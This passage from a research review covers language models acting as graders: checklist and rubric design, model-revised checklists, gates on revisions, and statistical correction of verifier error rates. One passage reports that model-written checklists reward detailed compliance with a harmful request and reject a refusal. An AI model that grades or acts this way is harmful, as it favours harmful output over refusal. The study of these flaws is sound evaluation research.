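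Splitting the search into two passes, one for errors of meaning and one for everything else, did not help either. With GPT-5.4 and the worked examples, a single pass had an F1 score of 48.7. Two passes scored 44.6 when the researchers joined the two error lists and 45.5 when a model merged them. The joined list contained slightly more real errors but many more false alarms.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), which covers 70 language pairs, finds that on some tasks models agree with human annotators about as well as the annotators agree with each other. The models have particular trouble with minor errors, rarer categories, and detecting that a translation is in the wrong language or variant. This is partly because low agreement between people makes the gold labels uncertain.

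Whether to ask for an error list therefore depends on what the evaluation is for. A translator who has to correct the text needs the list, but bare scores can be sorted directly to show which translations a person should review first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used bare scores in this way for translations from Pali and left the diagnosis of errors to a separate step.

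### Which changes to a rubric help

Examples also helped when Huynh and colleagues changed the rubrics for essays. They gave each criterion its own call, with background information and three scored essays (one good, one average and one poor). GPT-4o's scores agreed with people's significantly better on all 13 criteria than with separate calls alone. For word choice on one topic, tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama-3.1-70B improved significantly on only two criteria and got worse on three, so examples that help one model may not help another.

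The examples help only if they fit the case being graded. Each instruction in InFoBench has its own yes/no questions, and the examples came from other instructions with different questions. Adding these examples and the background barely changed GPT-4o's agreement with people (0.464 to 0.471) and slightly lowered Llama's (0.445 to 0.426).

Explaining the scores of sample essays may matter more than the number of samples. The original rubrics for an overall essay score had 10 to 18 sample essays. Cutting these to three significantly lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people on two topics and raised it on a third. Only the samples for the first two topics came with explanations of their scores. However, the third topic also had a rubric specific to it, which could explain the different result.

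Poor examples can make a model perform worse. When Popov and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 examples from the public WMT annotations, which their experts had converted to RATE, its average F1 score fell to 37.0, from 39.3 without examples. Examples that several linguists had agreed on raised the score. Using up to eight examples instead of two made little difference to the average.

Having a model elaborate the rubric (metaprompting) is riskier. In the RAND experiments, it made little difference on essays for most models, but on HarmBench it raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8% to 43.6%. Three other models had errors of 43.6% or 43.7%. Such similar errors suggest that the new prompt made all four models give nearly the same grade regardless of the response. This looks more like a problem with one prompt than evidence against detailed rubrics in general, and grading a few obvious cases by hand would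 probably have revealed it.

Clearer wording can also make verifiers agree on the wrong answer. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying parts of a rubric without using human labels increased agreement among model verifiers but not their agreement with people. If the clarification turns "concise" into a limit of 100 words, all the verifiers will count words, even if the human raters meant something else. A developer can detect this mismatch only by comparing the verdicts with human labels.

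Some disagreement will remain under any rubric. On InFoBench, both models agreed with the experts' overall scores significantly better when all three experts gave the same score.

### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Comparison | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furuhashi and colleagues, choosing between answers | Checklist or none | Verifier and answers | No checklist was worst for 6 of 8 models; selective use helped significantly in 20 of 48 cases |
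| Furuhashi and colleagues, scores from 1 to 5 | Checklist or none | Verifier and answers | No significant gain from selective use |
| Pu and colleagues | Checklist or none | Verifier and outputs | Better scores on understanding tasks for all 5 models; mixed results for comparisons |
| Dev and colleagues, against the baselines | Stronger or weaker verifier | Full rubric in one call | Stronger models had 9 to 25 points less error |
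| Dev and colleagues, within each model | Full rubric or broken-up rubric | Verifier and outputs | Full rubric better in 17 of 20 comparisons |
| Huynh and colleagues, InFoBench | Separate calls or one call | Verifier, questions and human answers | Separate calls much better (tau of 0.464 against 0.167 for GPT-4o) |
| Huynh and colleagues, essays | With or without examples and background | Verifier, criteria and separate calls | GPT-4o better on all 13 criteria; Llama better on 2 and worse on 3 |
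| Zhang, ASQA | Split the candidate or judge it whole | Verifier, inputs and level of detail in the prompt | Splitting 7 to 16 points worse |
| Zhang, ASQA | Split the reference or judge the candidate whole | Verifier, inputs and level of detail in the prompt | Splitting 12 to 21 points better; order reversed under looser labels |
| Lavie and colleagues | Error list or ESA-style score | Translations only; model and number of runs differed | Error list better on single passages, worse on whole systems |
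| Popov and colleagues | Full definitions or brief instructions | GPT-5.2 and translations | Definitions worse without examples, better with short ones; rankings no better than with brief instructions |

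## Who writes the checklist, people or models

GPT-4o wrote all the checklists that Furuhashi and colleagues tested, and some items that looked reasonable still moved the verifier's scores away from the human ones. Whoever writes a checklist can only use what they know about the task. Chen and colleagues sort criteria by whether they are based on the task itself, behaviour seen in actual outputs, or outside knowledge such as professional standards. The invented criteria below illustrate each kind for the bus summary.

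| Author | Likely criterion |
|---|---|
| An expert who knows what readers need | The summary states that the office cannot separate the effects of the fare cut and the new line |
| A model that sees only the request for a summary | The summary is concise and covers the main points |
| A model that also sees sample summaries, or checklists from similar tasks | The summary gives the 2025 ridership figure and mentions both changes of March 2025 |
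| A model that sees which summaries people accepted or rejected | A percentage calculated from the note's totals is acceptable |

### Human and model checklists for the same answers

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared checklists written by people and by models on 1,147 pairs of answers. For each pair, the verifier had to pick the answer that people had preferred. The researchers took the pairs from public collections and kept only difficult ones. In many, the worse answer looks better because it is at least one and a half times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone.

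Nine experts wrote the checklists without seeing the answers. For each request, two people drafted lists and a senior reviewer merged them, usually into four to six yes/no criteria. The lists include requirements the user did not state, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Verifier | No checklist | Self-generated | Human-written |
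|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Without a checklist, two of the seven models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the researchers had selected pairs in which the worse answer was misleadingly attractive. Checklists that the models wrote themselves helped every model, but five gained less than five points. Human-written checklists added another 22 to 28 points. The differences would presumably be smaller on ordinary pairs, where the better answer is easier to recognise.

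Generating more criteria did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four generated checklists per request and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with only two criteria drawn at random from the human lists.

The effect was largest on the roughly 80 safety questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly on 33.8% of them without a checklist, 31.3% with its own checklist and 95.0% with the human-written one. One request was for a detailed description of a real singer's headless body. The human-written checklist required a refusal, while a model's checklist required sensory detail about the neck and feet, so the verifier rejected the refusal.

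The prompt for writing these checklists partly explains such cases. It asks for criteria to judge whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives", which rewards compliance with a harmful request. Other methods of generating checklists scored only 29% to 39% on safety, so this prompt is not the whole explanation. A person who writes a criterion requiring refusal has also already decided that refusal is appropriate, which is the hardest part of the judgement, so the verifier only has to recognise a refusal.

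The same problem occurs in harmless requests. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written checklist required the answer to ask for the missing information. The model-written one covered the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed a 3% rate beat one that asked for the missing information.

Across five generation methods, the models reproduced only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the models' criteria matched no human one. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, since people can leave a sensible criterion off a list of five. Their matching rule also rejected any criterion noticeably broader than the human version.

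### Why human checklists stop at about 85%

Even with human checklists, no model scored above 85.3%. Some of the remaining errors arise when the verifier turns its checklist results into a verdict. In one case, the user needed a complete replacement for a function. The verifier marked answer B as failing this requirement but chose B anyway for its better explanation. In another, both answers met every criterion, and the verifier added a new one to break the tie. A fixed pass rule would prevent the first error, but the second needs a checklist that better distinguishes between answers.

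Zhang and colleagues also had two people judge 100 of the pairs. With human-written checklists, the people were right 92% of the time and Gemini 83%. With checklists written by Gemini, the people were right 61% of the time and Gemini 54%. This is the best evidence that the checklists cause most of the gap in accuracy, because careful human readers also did badly with the generated ones. The 92% result also suggests that even a judge who applied the human-written checklists perfectly would score below 100%.

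### A checklist that lowers accuracy

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that a checklist a model writes for itself can be worse than none. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and 10,200 pairs of chatbot answers with human preferences from PPE. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B each wrote the criteria and then applied them. The last row shows the researchers' own method, recursive rubric decomposition (RRD).

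| Checklist | GPT-4o: JudgeBench | GPT-4o: PPE | Llama: JudgeBench | Llama: PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written from the question and eight sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| RRD | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

In Shen and colleagues' study, checklists written from the question alone lowered both models' scores by 10 to 16 points, whereas all seven models in the *RubricBench* comparison gained from them. The most likely reason for the difference is the verifiers' instructions. In *RubricBench*, the verifier sees the request, both answers and the whole checklist, then gives an overall verdict, so it can still rely on its own impression of the answers if the criteria are poor. Shen and colleagues show the verifier one answer and one criterion at a time, without the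 question, and forbid it to use outside knowledge. A program then counts the criteria marked yes. Without the question or permission to use its knowledge of law, a verifier asked whether an answer "correctly considers" some legal rules can do little more than check that the answer mentions them.

The procedure also makes ties likely, since two fluent answers can meet the same general criteria. The program picks an answer only if its total is higher than the other's. If ties counted as errors, that would explain how accuracy could fall below 50%.

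The choice of questions matters too. Many JudgeBench questions have one right answer, but the prompt for writing criteria forbids giving the answer away, even though an example it recommends, "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa", does so. This can't be the main reason accuracy fell, because it fell by about as much on PPE, where people had stated which answer they preferred.

Scores on *RubricBench* had more room to improve because the researchers had chosen pairs that mislead an unaided verifier. The model with the lowest starting score gained the most, 19 points. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested the same pairs in *Support Vector Rubrics*. GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% without a checklist and 60.3% with its own, while GPT-OSS-120B still gained about four points and Gemini 3 Flash about two. A checklist that a strong verifier writes itself seems to make little difference when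 the verifier already sees the task and both answers. Nobody has yet run both judging procedures on the same pairs with the same checklists, which would settle how much the procedure matters.

### Splitting criteria that too many answers meet

RRD tries to replace general criteria with ones that separate good answers from better ones:

1. A model writes criteria from the question and eight sample answers, four each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.
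2. If more than two sample answers meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones.
3. The software removes criteria that overlap with or contradict others, and any that favour answers from a much weaker model, Llama-3-8B, over GPT-4o's.
4. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, and the software then gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree with each other.

The weighting follows from a bound on the error rate. Suppose each of m criteria leans towards the better answer by μ on average, with noise of variance σ², and the noise of any two criteria has correlation ρ. With equal weights,

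chance of a wrong choice ≤ exp(−m × μ² / (2σ² × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ])).

Ten criteria with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 count as only 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent criteria, and adding more at the same correlation would never raise that above 2. Lengthening a checklist with items that measure the same quality therefore adds little. In the JudgeBench test with GPT-4o, weighting the criteria to account for their correlation raised accuracy from 70.0% to 73.3%.

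The sample answers contributed much more. When they all came from GPT-4o, the full method reached only 62.3%, so about 11 of the 17.7 points gained over no checklist depended on Gemini's answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the stronger model, and its solutions can pass on knowledge that GPT-4o lacks. GPT-4o's checklists may have helped the small verifiers in Furuhashi and colleagues' tests in the same way. A fairer baseline would give the same eight answers to the verifier without a checklist.

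Splitting can also add criteria the user never asked for. One user wanted a sales email "as short as possible". Refinement expanded the checklist from seven criteria, including a 100-word limit, to 30, including a metaphor, a case study, statistics, specific dollar amounts and an explanation of the technical steps. No short email could meet all 30. When Sun and colleagues reproduced RRD with GPT-OSS-120B on RubricBench, it scored 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% for checklists the model generated in the ordinary way.

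### Borrowing criteria from similar questions

A model can also start from criteria that experts wrote for other questions. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B write checklists for medical questions from HealthBench. For each question, the software first found the 20 most similar ones and added their physician-written criteria to the prompt.

Adding examples to the prompt reduced the share of physicians' criteria that had no close counterpart in the model's list from 56.4% to 41.2%. Invented criteria fell from 55.7% to 41.6%, and the share of overlapping pairs rose from 12.6% to 17.0%. In a test of the lists in use, a small model scored physician-written answers with both the generated and the physicians' criteria. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 without examples, 0.47 with randomly chosen examples and 0.55 with examples from similar questions.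 Examples from similar questions helped most, but a correlation of 0.55 is still too low for the generated lists to replace the physicians' lists.

Part of the benefit is that the examples show the model the format. In HealthBench, an answer collects the points of every criterion it meets, so a criterion that describes a fault has negative points. For a question from a woman in labour at a small rural health post, the model without examples gave −5 points to "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", so a good answer would lose five points. All five negative criteria on the list had this mistake, and an answer that met all ten criteria would have scored zero. With examples from similar questions, only one of the twelve criteria had it. Such mistakes may explain why the average score was −0.04 without examples, compared with 0.37 under the physicians'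 criteria. Even random examples raised it to 0.40.

### Learning criteria from labelled pairs

Sun and colleagues do without expert checklists but need a large number of human preferences. They took 36,591 pairs from a public collection, HelpSteer3, and asked a model which criterion would distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one. The results form a shared bank of criteria. For each new request, a small trained network selects up to six criteria from the bank before anyone sees the answers. A verifier compares the two answers on each criterion, and a program computes

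score = sum of (relevance to the request × general weight × comparison).

The comparison is +1 if only the first answer passes the criterion, −1 if only the second does and 0 if both do equally well. A further 0.25 is added if the first answer is better on that criterion, or subtracted if the second is, which separates answers that both pass. In each of three rounds of training, the method looks for pairs that the current criteria rank wrongly or get right by only a small margin, has a model write plausible but worse answers to the same requests, and adds criteria that tell the answers apart. These borderline pairs act like the support vectors in a classic machine-learning method, which gave the system its name.

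With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the learned criteria scored 82.8% on RubricBench and the human checklists scored 83.1%. The learned criteria fell short mainly on safety, where they scored 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for the human checklists.

The result shows that a model can apply learned criteria about as well as human ones, but not that models have become good at working out the standard for themselves, because the standard came from tens of thousands of human choices. RubricBench also drew some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose wording overlapped with the test, but the method could still have learned the habits of HelpSteer3's annotators. Scoring it only on the RubricBench pairs from other collections would help show whether it did.

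### Asking a model to improve a good checklist

A checklist can start rejecting most correct reports after a model revises it to fix gaps and ambiguities. Asgari and colleagues began with six hand-written criteria for their cloud-security reports. These criteria passed 97.2% of correct reports. Claude models then revised them over four rounds, looking for unclear wording and for flaws that no criterion would catch. After the fourth round, Opus 5.5's criteria passed only 5.6% of correct reports, and those from a second run passed 11.1%.

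The most common addition was a requirement to give advice on fixing the problems. The lists for the 12 environments contained one such criterion at the start and 13 after four rounds of revision by Opus. The task did not call for advice, and the correct reports gave none. In the payroll environment, the revised list required reports to give advice, mention missing logs on a second storage account, and name at least one minor weakness. All three correct reports failed all three criteria.

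The prompt probably encouraged this. It included the instruction that any "incomplete" report should fail, but not what a complete report contains, so a model looking for gaps will find some. Still, the prompt is typical of what a developer might write, and it allowed the reviser to leave a list unchanged.

Tests written by a model did not reveal this kind of fault. Asgari and colleagues tried them on Opus's draft checklist, which passed only 5.6% of correct reports. The model wrote test reports and labeled each as pass or fail, a verifier graded them, and the model revised the criteria wherever the grades and labels differed. The grades matched the labels on 71 or 72 of 72 reports in every round, but after three rounds the checklist still passed 5.6% of the actual correct reports. The model's own examples of good reports included advice on repairs, so they met the unnecessary criteria.

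Outside labels did reveal the problem. Opus received 36 reports from four of the 12 environments, each marked pass or fail, along with the verifier's answers under the draft checklist. It then revised the checklist once, making advice optional and adding the open criterion on all remaining real weaknesses in the inventory. After the revision, 80.6% to 83.3% of correct reports passed, and the checklist still caught every flawed report that the draft had caught. In the eight environments that had supplied no labels, 75.0% of correct reports passed, so most of the improvement carried over.

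Further self-review then removed much of what had been learned from the labels. The table shows two starting points, the hand-written list and the list corrected with labels. The last column covers the 12 reports that omit a weakness the list's author had not foreseen.

| Reviser | Hand-written list: correct reports passed | Corrected list: unforeseen omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 97.2% | 100% |
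| Opus, two runs | 5.6% and 11.1% | 25.0% and 8.3% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Opus, number of criteria fixed | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, only deleting or merging | At least 97.2% | 100% |

Opus deleted the open criterion in nearly every environment, and in one note described it as vague. Sonnet replaced the criterion with a list of the weaknesses it expected. In some environments, Haiku added a statement that the inventory contained no further weakness. There are so few of these reports that a single verdict moves the last column by eight points, but the drop from 100% to 25% or less is far too large to be chance.

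The effect also appeared with human labels. On RAGTruth, a revision based on 48 labelled answers raised the share of faithful answers that passed from 42.9% to 71.4% on a separate test set. One round of self-review then lowered it to 46.4%. In the corresponding review for SummEdits, the reviser explained that it had "tightened leniency clauses a literal judge could exploit". Those clauses had been added because of the labels, which the reviser had not seen.

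Letting the reviser only delete or merge criteria was the safest option, but it sometimes did harm. On SummEdits, merged criteria became longer, and the share of consistent summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 70.6%.

### Accepting or rejecting each revision

Asgari and colleagues propose testing changes to a checklist before accepting them, as software teams do with code. They compared four gates, which are rules for deciding which proposed changes to keep. Two of the gates use the unique catches and false-alarm blame from their Shapley analysis. The results are for the cloud reports in the eight environments not set aside for calibration.

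| Gate | Rule | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Accept the whole revision if correct passes and catches each drop by fewer than two on the labelled reports, and no unforeseen omission slips through | Accepted a revision by Sonnet that changed no verdict in the four labelled environments but cut correct passes from 95.8% to 70.8% in the other eight |
| Protected origin | Keep criteria that came from people or labels. Block new ones that fail more than half of all reports | New criteria that failed a minority of reports got through, and correct passes fell to 83.3% in one case |
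| Attribution | Block deletions that lose a unique catch, and additions that fail a correct report. Apply both tests to rewrites | Allowed the deletion of the open criterion, leaving 25% to 50% of unforeseen omissions caught |
| Attribution and protected origin | Apply both sets of rules | Kept 9 of 10 revised checklists within five points of their starting quality. In the tenth, correct passes fell from 75.0% to 58.3% |

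The attribution gate failed because the omissions were rare. To keep the test fair, the gate did not use the label of the report it was scoring. Each environment had only one report with an unforeseen omission, so without that label there was no evidence that the open criterion caught anything. Asgari and colleagues recommend at least two labelled examples of every rare flaw. Protecting criteria based on who wrote them avoids the problem because it needs no examples, but it would also protect a bad criterion written by a person.

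The combined gate's one failure came from the software that matches old and new criteria by their wording. Sonnet had rewritten the open criterion so heavily that the software treated it as a new one. In some environments, the rewritten criterion failed only one correct report, so when that report's label was held out, the gate again had no evidence against the criterion.

On RAGTruth, the combined gate kept the share of faithful answers passed at 71.4% after two rounds, compared with 48.2% without a gate. On SummEdits, the share started at 78.4% and fell to 68.6% with the gate and 58.8% without it, so the gate recovered only about half the loss. Much of what had been learned from the SummEdits labels was in single clauses within longer criteria, and the gate could not protect those clauses separately.

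A gate also preserves faults in the original checklist. The hand-written checklist still caught none of the unforeseen omissions after Opus had revised it for four rounds under the combined gate.

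## Measuring error rates, and what repeated votes can fix

The gates for checklist revisions needed labelled reports to distinguish good changes from bad ones. Measuring how often a model errs also requires labels, because the share of outputs that a verifier flags can differ greatly from the share that are flawed.

### Rare errors and wrong flags

Suppose a verifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 5% of the outputs are flawed. Out of 1,000 outputs, it catches 45 of the 50 flawed ones and raises false alarms on 95 of the 950 correct ones. It therefore flags 140 outputs, or 14%, and only 45 of those flags (32%) are right. The same verifier looks much better when errors are common:

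| Flawed outputs | Outputs flagged | Flags that are right | Passed outputs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 26% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

Catching more errors would hardly raise the share of flags that are right. If 5% of outputs were flawed, that share would be 34% even with perfect sensitivity. Raising specificity to 99% instead would bring it to 83%, because nearly all wrong flags come from the large number of correct outputs.

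Reading the flagged outputs shows how many flags are right, but not how many errors the verifier missed. The missed errors are in the passed outputs, and only about one in 172 of those is flawed. A random sample of 200 from all outputs would contain about ten flawed ones, and if the verifier caught nine of them, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 55% to almost 100%. Planting errors supplies more flawed outputs, but planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones, and a checklist that rejects nearly everything can still score high accuracy on such a set.

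### From the flag rate to the error rate

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, simple algebra recovers the true error rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of outputs that a verifier flags (the flag rate), with x as the share of flawed outputs, gives

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × x,

and solving for x gives

x = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

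In the example, x = (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04/0.8, which is 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model verifiers. The denominator is Youden's J, the same quantity that shrinks the differences between models.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model that had sorted 65,704 pairs of review comments into similar and dissimilar. On labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar ones (87.1%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8%). If it marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the formula would give a negative share of similar pairs, which the paper sets to zero.

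With so few labels, the corrected share is very uncertain. If that model marked 10% of pairs as similar, the corrected share would be 8.1%. But three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. The corrected share would be 11% at the lowest of those rates and 1% at the highest.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that takes this into account. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, and writing f for the flag rate on n outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is

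[f(1 − f)/n + x² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − x)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₂] / (sens + spec − 1)²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of labelled flawed and labelled correct outputs. Running the verifier on more outputs shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on human labels, and the denominator magnifies all three. The table shows the resulting 95% margin of error when 20% of outputs are flawed, people have labelled 100 of each kind, and the verifier has read a very large number.

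| Sensitivity and specificity | Denominator before squaring | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | ±3.9 points |
| 90% | 0.8 | ±6.1 points |
| 80% | 0.6 | ±10.8 points |
| 70% | 0.4 | ±18.5 points |
| 60% | 0.2 | ±39.6 points |

When errors are rare, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one made without a verifier. With 5% flawed outputs, a 90% accurate verifier and the same 200 labels, the margin is about ±7 points, so the interval includes zero. If people checked 200 random outputs themselves, the margin would be ±3 points. Finding 100 naturally flawed outputs to label would mean reading about 2,000, which would by itself measure the rate to within one point.

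Lee and colleagues work out when the verifier is worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and there are many labels, the corrected estimate beats a plain human count only when between 17% and 83% of outputs are flawed. They tested seven verifiers against users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. None met the condition for being worth using, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

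The correction works when its assumptions hold. In simulations with 1,000 outputs and 200 labels, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals based on raw verdicts almost never did. But corrected intervals can still be too wide to be useful. They were 18 to 27 points wide for six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena.

Lee and colleagues also use a small pilot to decide how to divide the labels, giving more to the kind of output that contributes more uncertainty. For the example with 5% flawed outputs, their rule assigns about 28 of the 200 labels to flawed outputs and 172 to correct ones, which reduces the margin from 7.0 to about 5.4 points.

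### Error rates measured on another model's outputs

According to Lee and colleagues, a developer comparing several models can measure the verifier's error rates once and reuse them, provided that the verifier's chances of rejecting a correct output and of accepting a flawed one don't depend on which model wrote the output. This holds even if some models make more errors than others.

That condition can easily fail. Suppose two models each err 5% of the time, but the second writes in an unusual style that raises the verifier's false-alarm rate from 10% to 15%. The verifier flags 18.75% of the second model's outputs. Correcting that figure with the verifier's error rates on the first model gives an estimated error rate of 10.9%, so the second model seems to err about twice as often as the first.

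Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with real models. Two verifiers graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. One verifier, Gemma 4 31B, judged both models about equally well in mathematics (J of 0.64 and 0.67). In biology, its J was 0.53 for Qwen's answers and only 0.18 for Gemma 3's. The table shows its estimates of Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

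| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Correction, shared error rates | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

In biology, correcting the verdicts with shared error rates gave a confident but wrong result for which model was better, and the estimate was further off than the raw verdicts. Measuring the error rates separately removed the false confidence but left an interval almost 100 points wide. The pattern was the same with the second verifier, Mistral Large.

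PPI++, the method in the last row, is a form of prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human labels and uses the verifier only to adjust them:

estimate = flawed share in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate on all outputs − flag rate on the labelled sample).

Suppose people find 12 flawed outputs in a random sample of 200, or 6%. The verifier flags 16% of that sample but only 14% of all outputs, so the sample probably contains slightly more errors than usual. To correct for this, we subtract λ times the 2-point difference from the human estimate. For a 90% accurate verifier and rare errors, the best λ is about 0.32, which lowers the estimate from 6% to 5.4%. With a poor verifier, λ approaches zero and the estimate stays close to the human count. This method therefore doesn't magnify noise as dividing by a small number does, but it needs new human labels for every model.

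PPI++ was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, but in biology it overstated Gemma's lead, and most of its intervals there missed the true value. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an alternative that includes the verifier's error rates in the estimate and can allow those rates to differ between kinds of output.

Fiedler recommends that every report state whether its figures are corrected, where the labels came from, and what the intervals cover. Fiedler also recommends reporting the sensitivity, specificity and J, and, for comparisons, the difference in J between the models. Even when that difference is near zero, correcting with shared error rates can give a wrong result. In mathematics, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the correction still produced a lead for Qwen that did not exist.

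### How many human labels a verifier saves

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much a verifier can reduce the need for human labels. If the verifier's verdicts are right no more often than the graded model's outputs are, any unbiased method that combines those verdicts with a random sample of human labels can at most halve the number of labels needed, however many outputs the verifier reads.

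The proof has two steps. Let ρ be the correlation between the verifier's verdicts and the true labels. Dorner and colleagues first show that no unbiased method can make n labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²),

and that prediction-powered inference reaches this bound when the verifier reads enough outputs. They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5 whenever the verifier agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the model is correct. The bound is then 2n.

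This result applies to the verifier in the running example because its verdicts are right 90% of the time, while the model's outputs are right 95% of the time. Its ρ² is about 0.25, so 200 labels with the verifier give as precise an estimate as 268 without it, and the margin of error shrinks from ±3.0 points to ±2.6. If half the outputs were flawed, 200 labels with the same verifier would be as precise as about 556 without it.

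High agreement with people doesn't guarantee any saving. If 10% of outputs are flawed and a program flags 10% at random, its flag rate matches the true rate and it agrees with the true labels 82% of the time. But its verdicts contain no information about which outputs are flawed.

In tests on the MMLU and MT-Bench benchmarks, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts increased the gain, but not beyond a factor of two for models as good as the verifier. The verifiers tested are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are current.

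The limit is less strict when checking an output is easier than producing it. According to Dorner and colleagues, a verifier that makes half as many mistakes as the graded model could reduce the number of labels needed to a quarter. This is a good reason to give verifiers reference solutions and expert checklists, which can make them far more accurate than they are without help. Grading a new model that is better than any available verifier will still require roughly as many human labels as before.

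### What repeated runs fix

Repeating a check and taking the majority verdict reduces the effect of chance variation between runs. If a verifier catches a certain error in 70% of runs, a majority of five runs catches it 84% of the time. But if it catches another error in only 30% of runs, the majority catches it 16% of the time. Voting makes the verifier's more frequent verdict more likely, whether that verdict is right or wrong, and it can't catch an error that every run misses.

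In Peng and colleagues' RuVerBench tests, most of the improvement from voting came within the first three to five votes, and it was larger for coding trajectories than for research reports. More votes changed little because the verifier made the remaining mistakes consistently. The overall scores on trajectories were already stable before voting, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.25 points for Seed 2.0 Pro and 1.08 for Qwen3.5-27B. Individual verdicts can still change between runs when the overall score is stable, since changes in opposite directions cancel out.

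Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how strongly a model's repeated judgments of the same item are correlated. Seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each judged ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. On the test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between runs was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten runs contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent runs.

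The conversion uses a formula from survey statistics. If each of k verdicts has an error of the same variance, and any two errors have correlation r, the variance of their average is 1 + (k − 1)r times as large as it would be for independent errors. The k verdicts are therefore worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. Five verdicts with r = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, and as with overlapping criteria, adding more never raises the number above 2.

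Mistaking consistency for accuracy can also distort estimates of a verifier's error rates. Some statistical methods infer these rates from how often the verifier's repeated verdicts differ, without human labels. Zhang and Martinez tested a standard version, which assumes that runs are independent, on 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set. Its 95% interval for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the true value, and it underestimated the total error rate every time. When a version also estimated the correlation between runs, its intervals contained the true value in 90% of cases on the balanced test set.

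### Different verifiers, same mistakes

Using several models instead of several runs of one reduces the correlation, though by less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify how one sentence relates to another. 100 people had answered each item. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 verifier configurations to check labels for online shopping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured newer models' errors in choosing the better of two answers.

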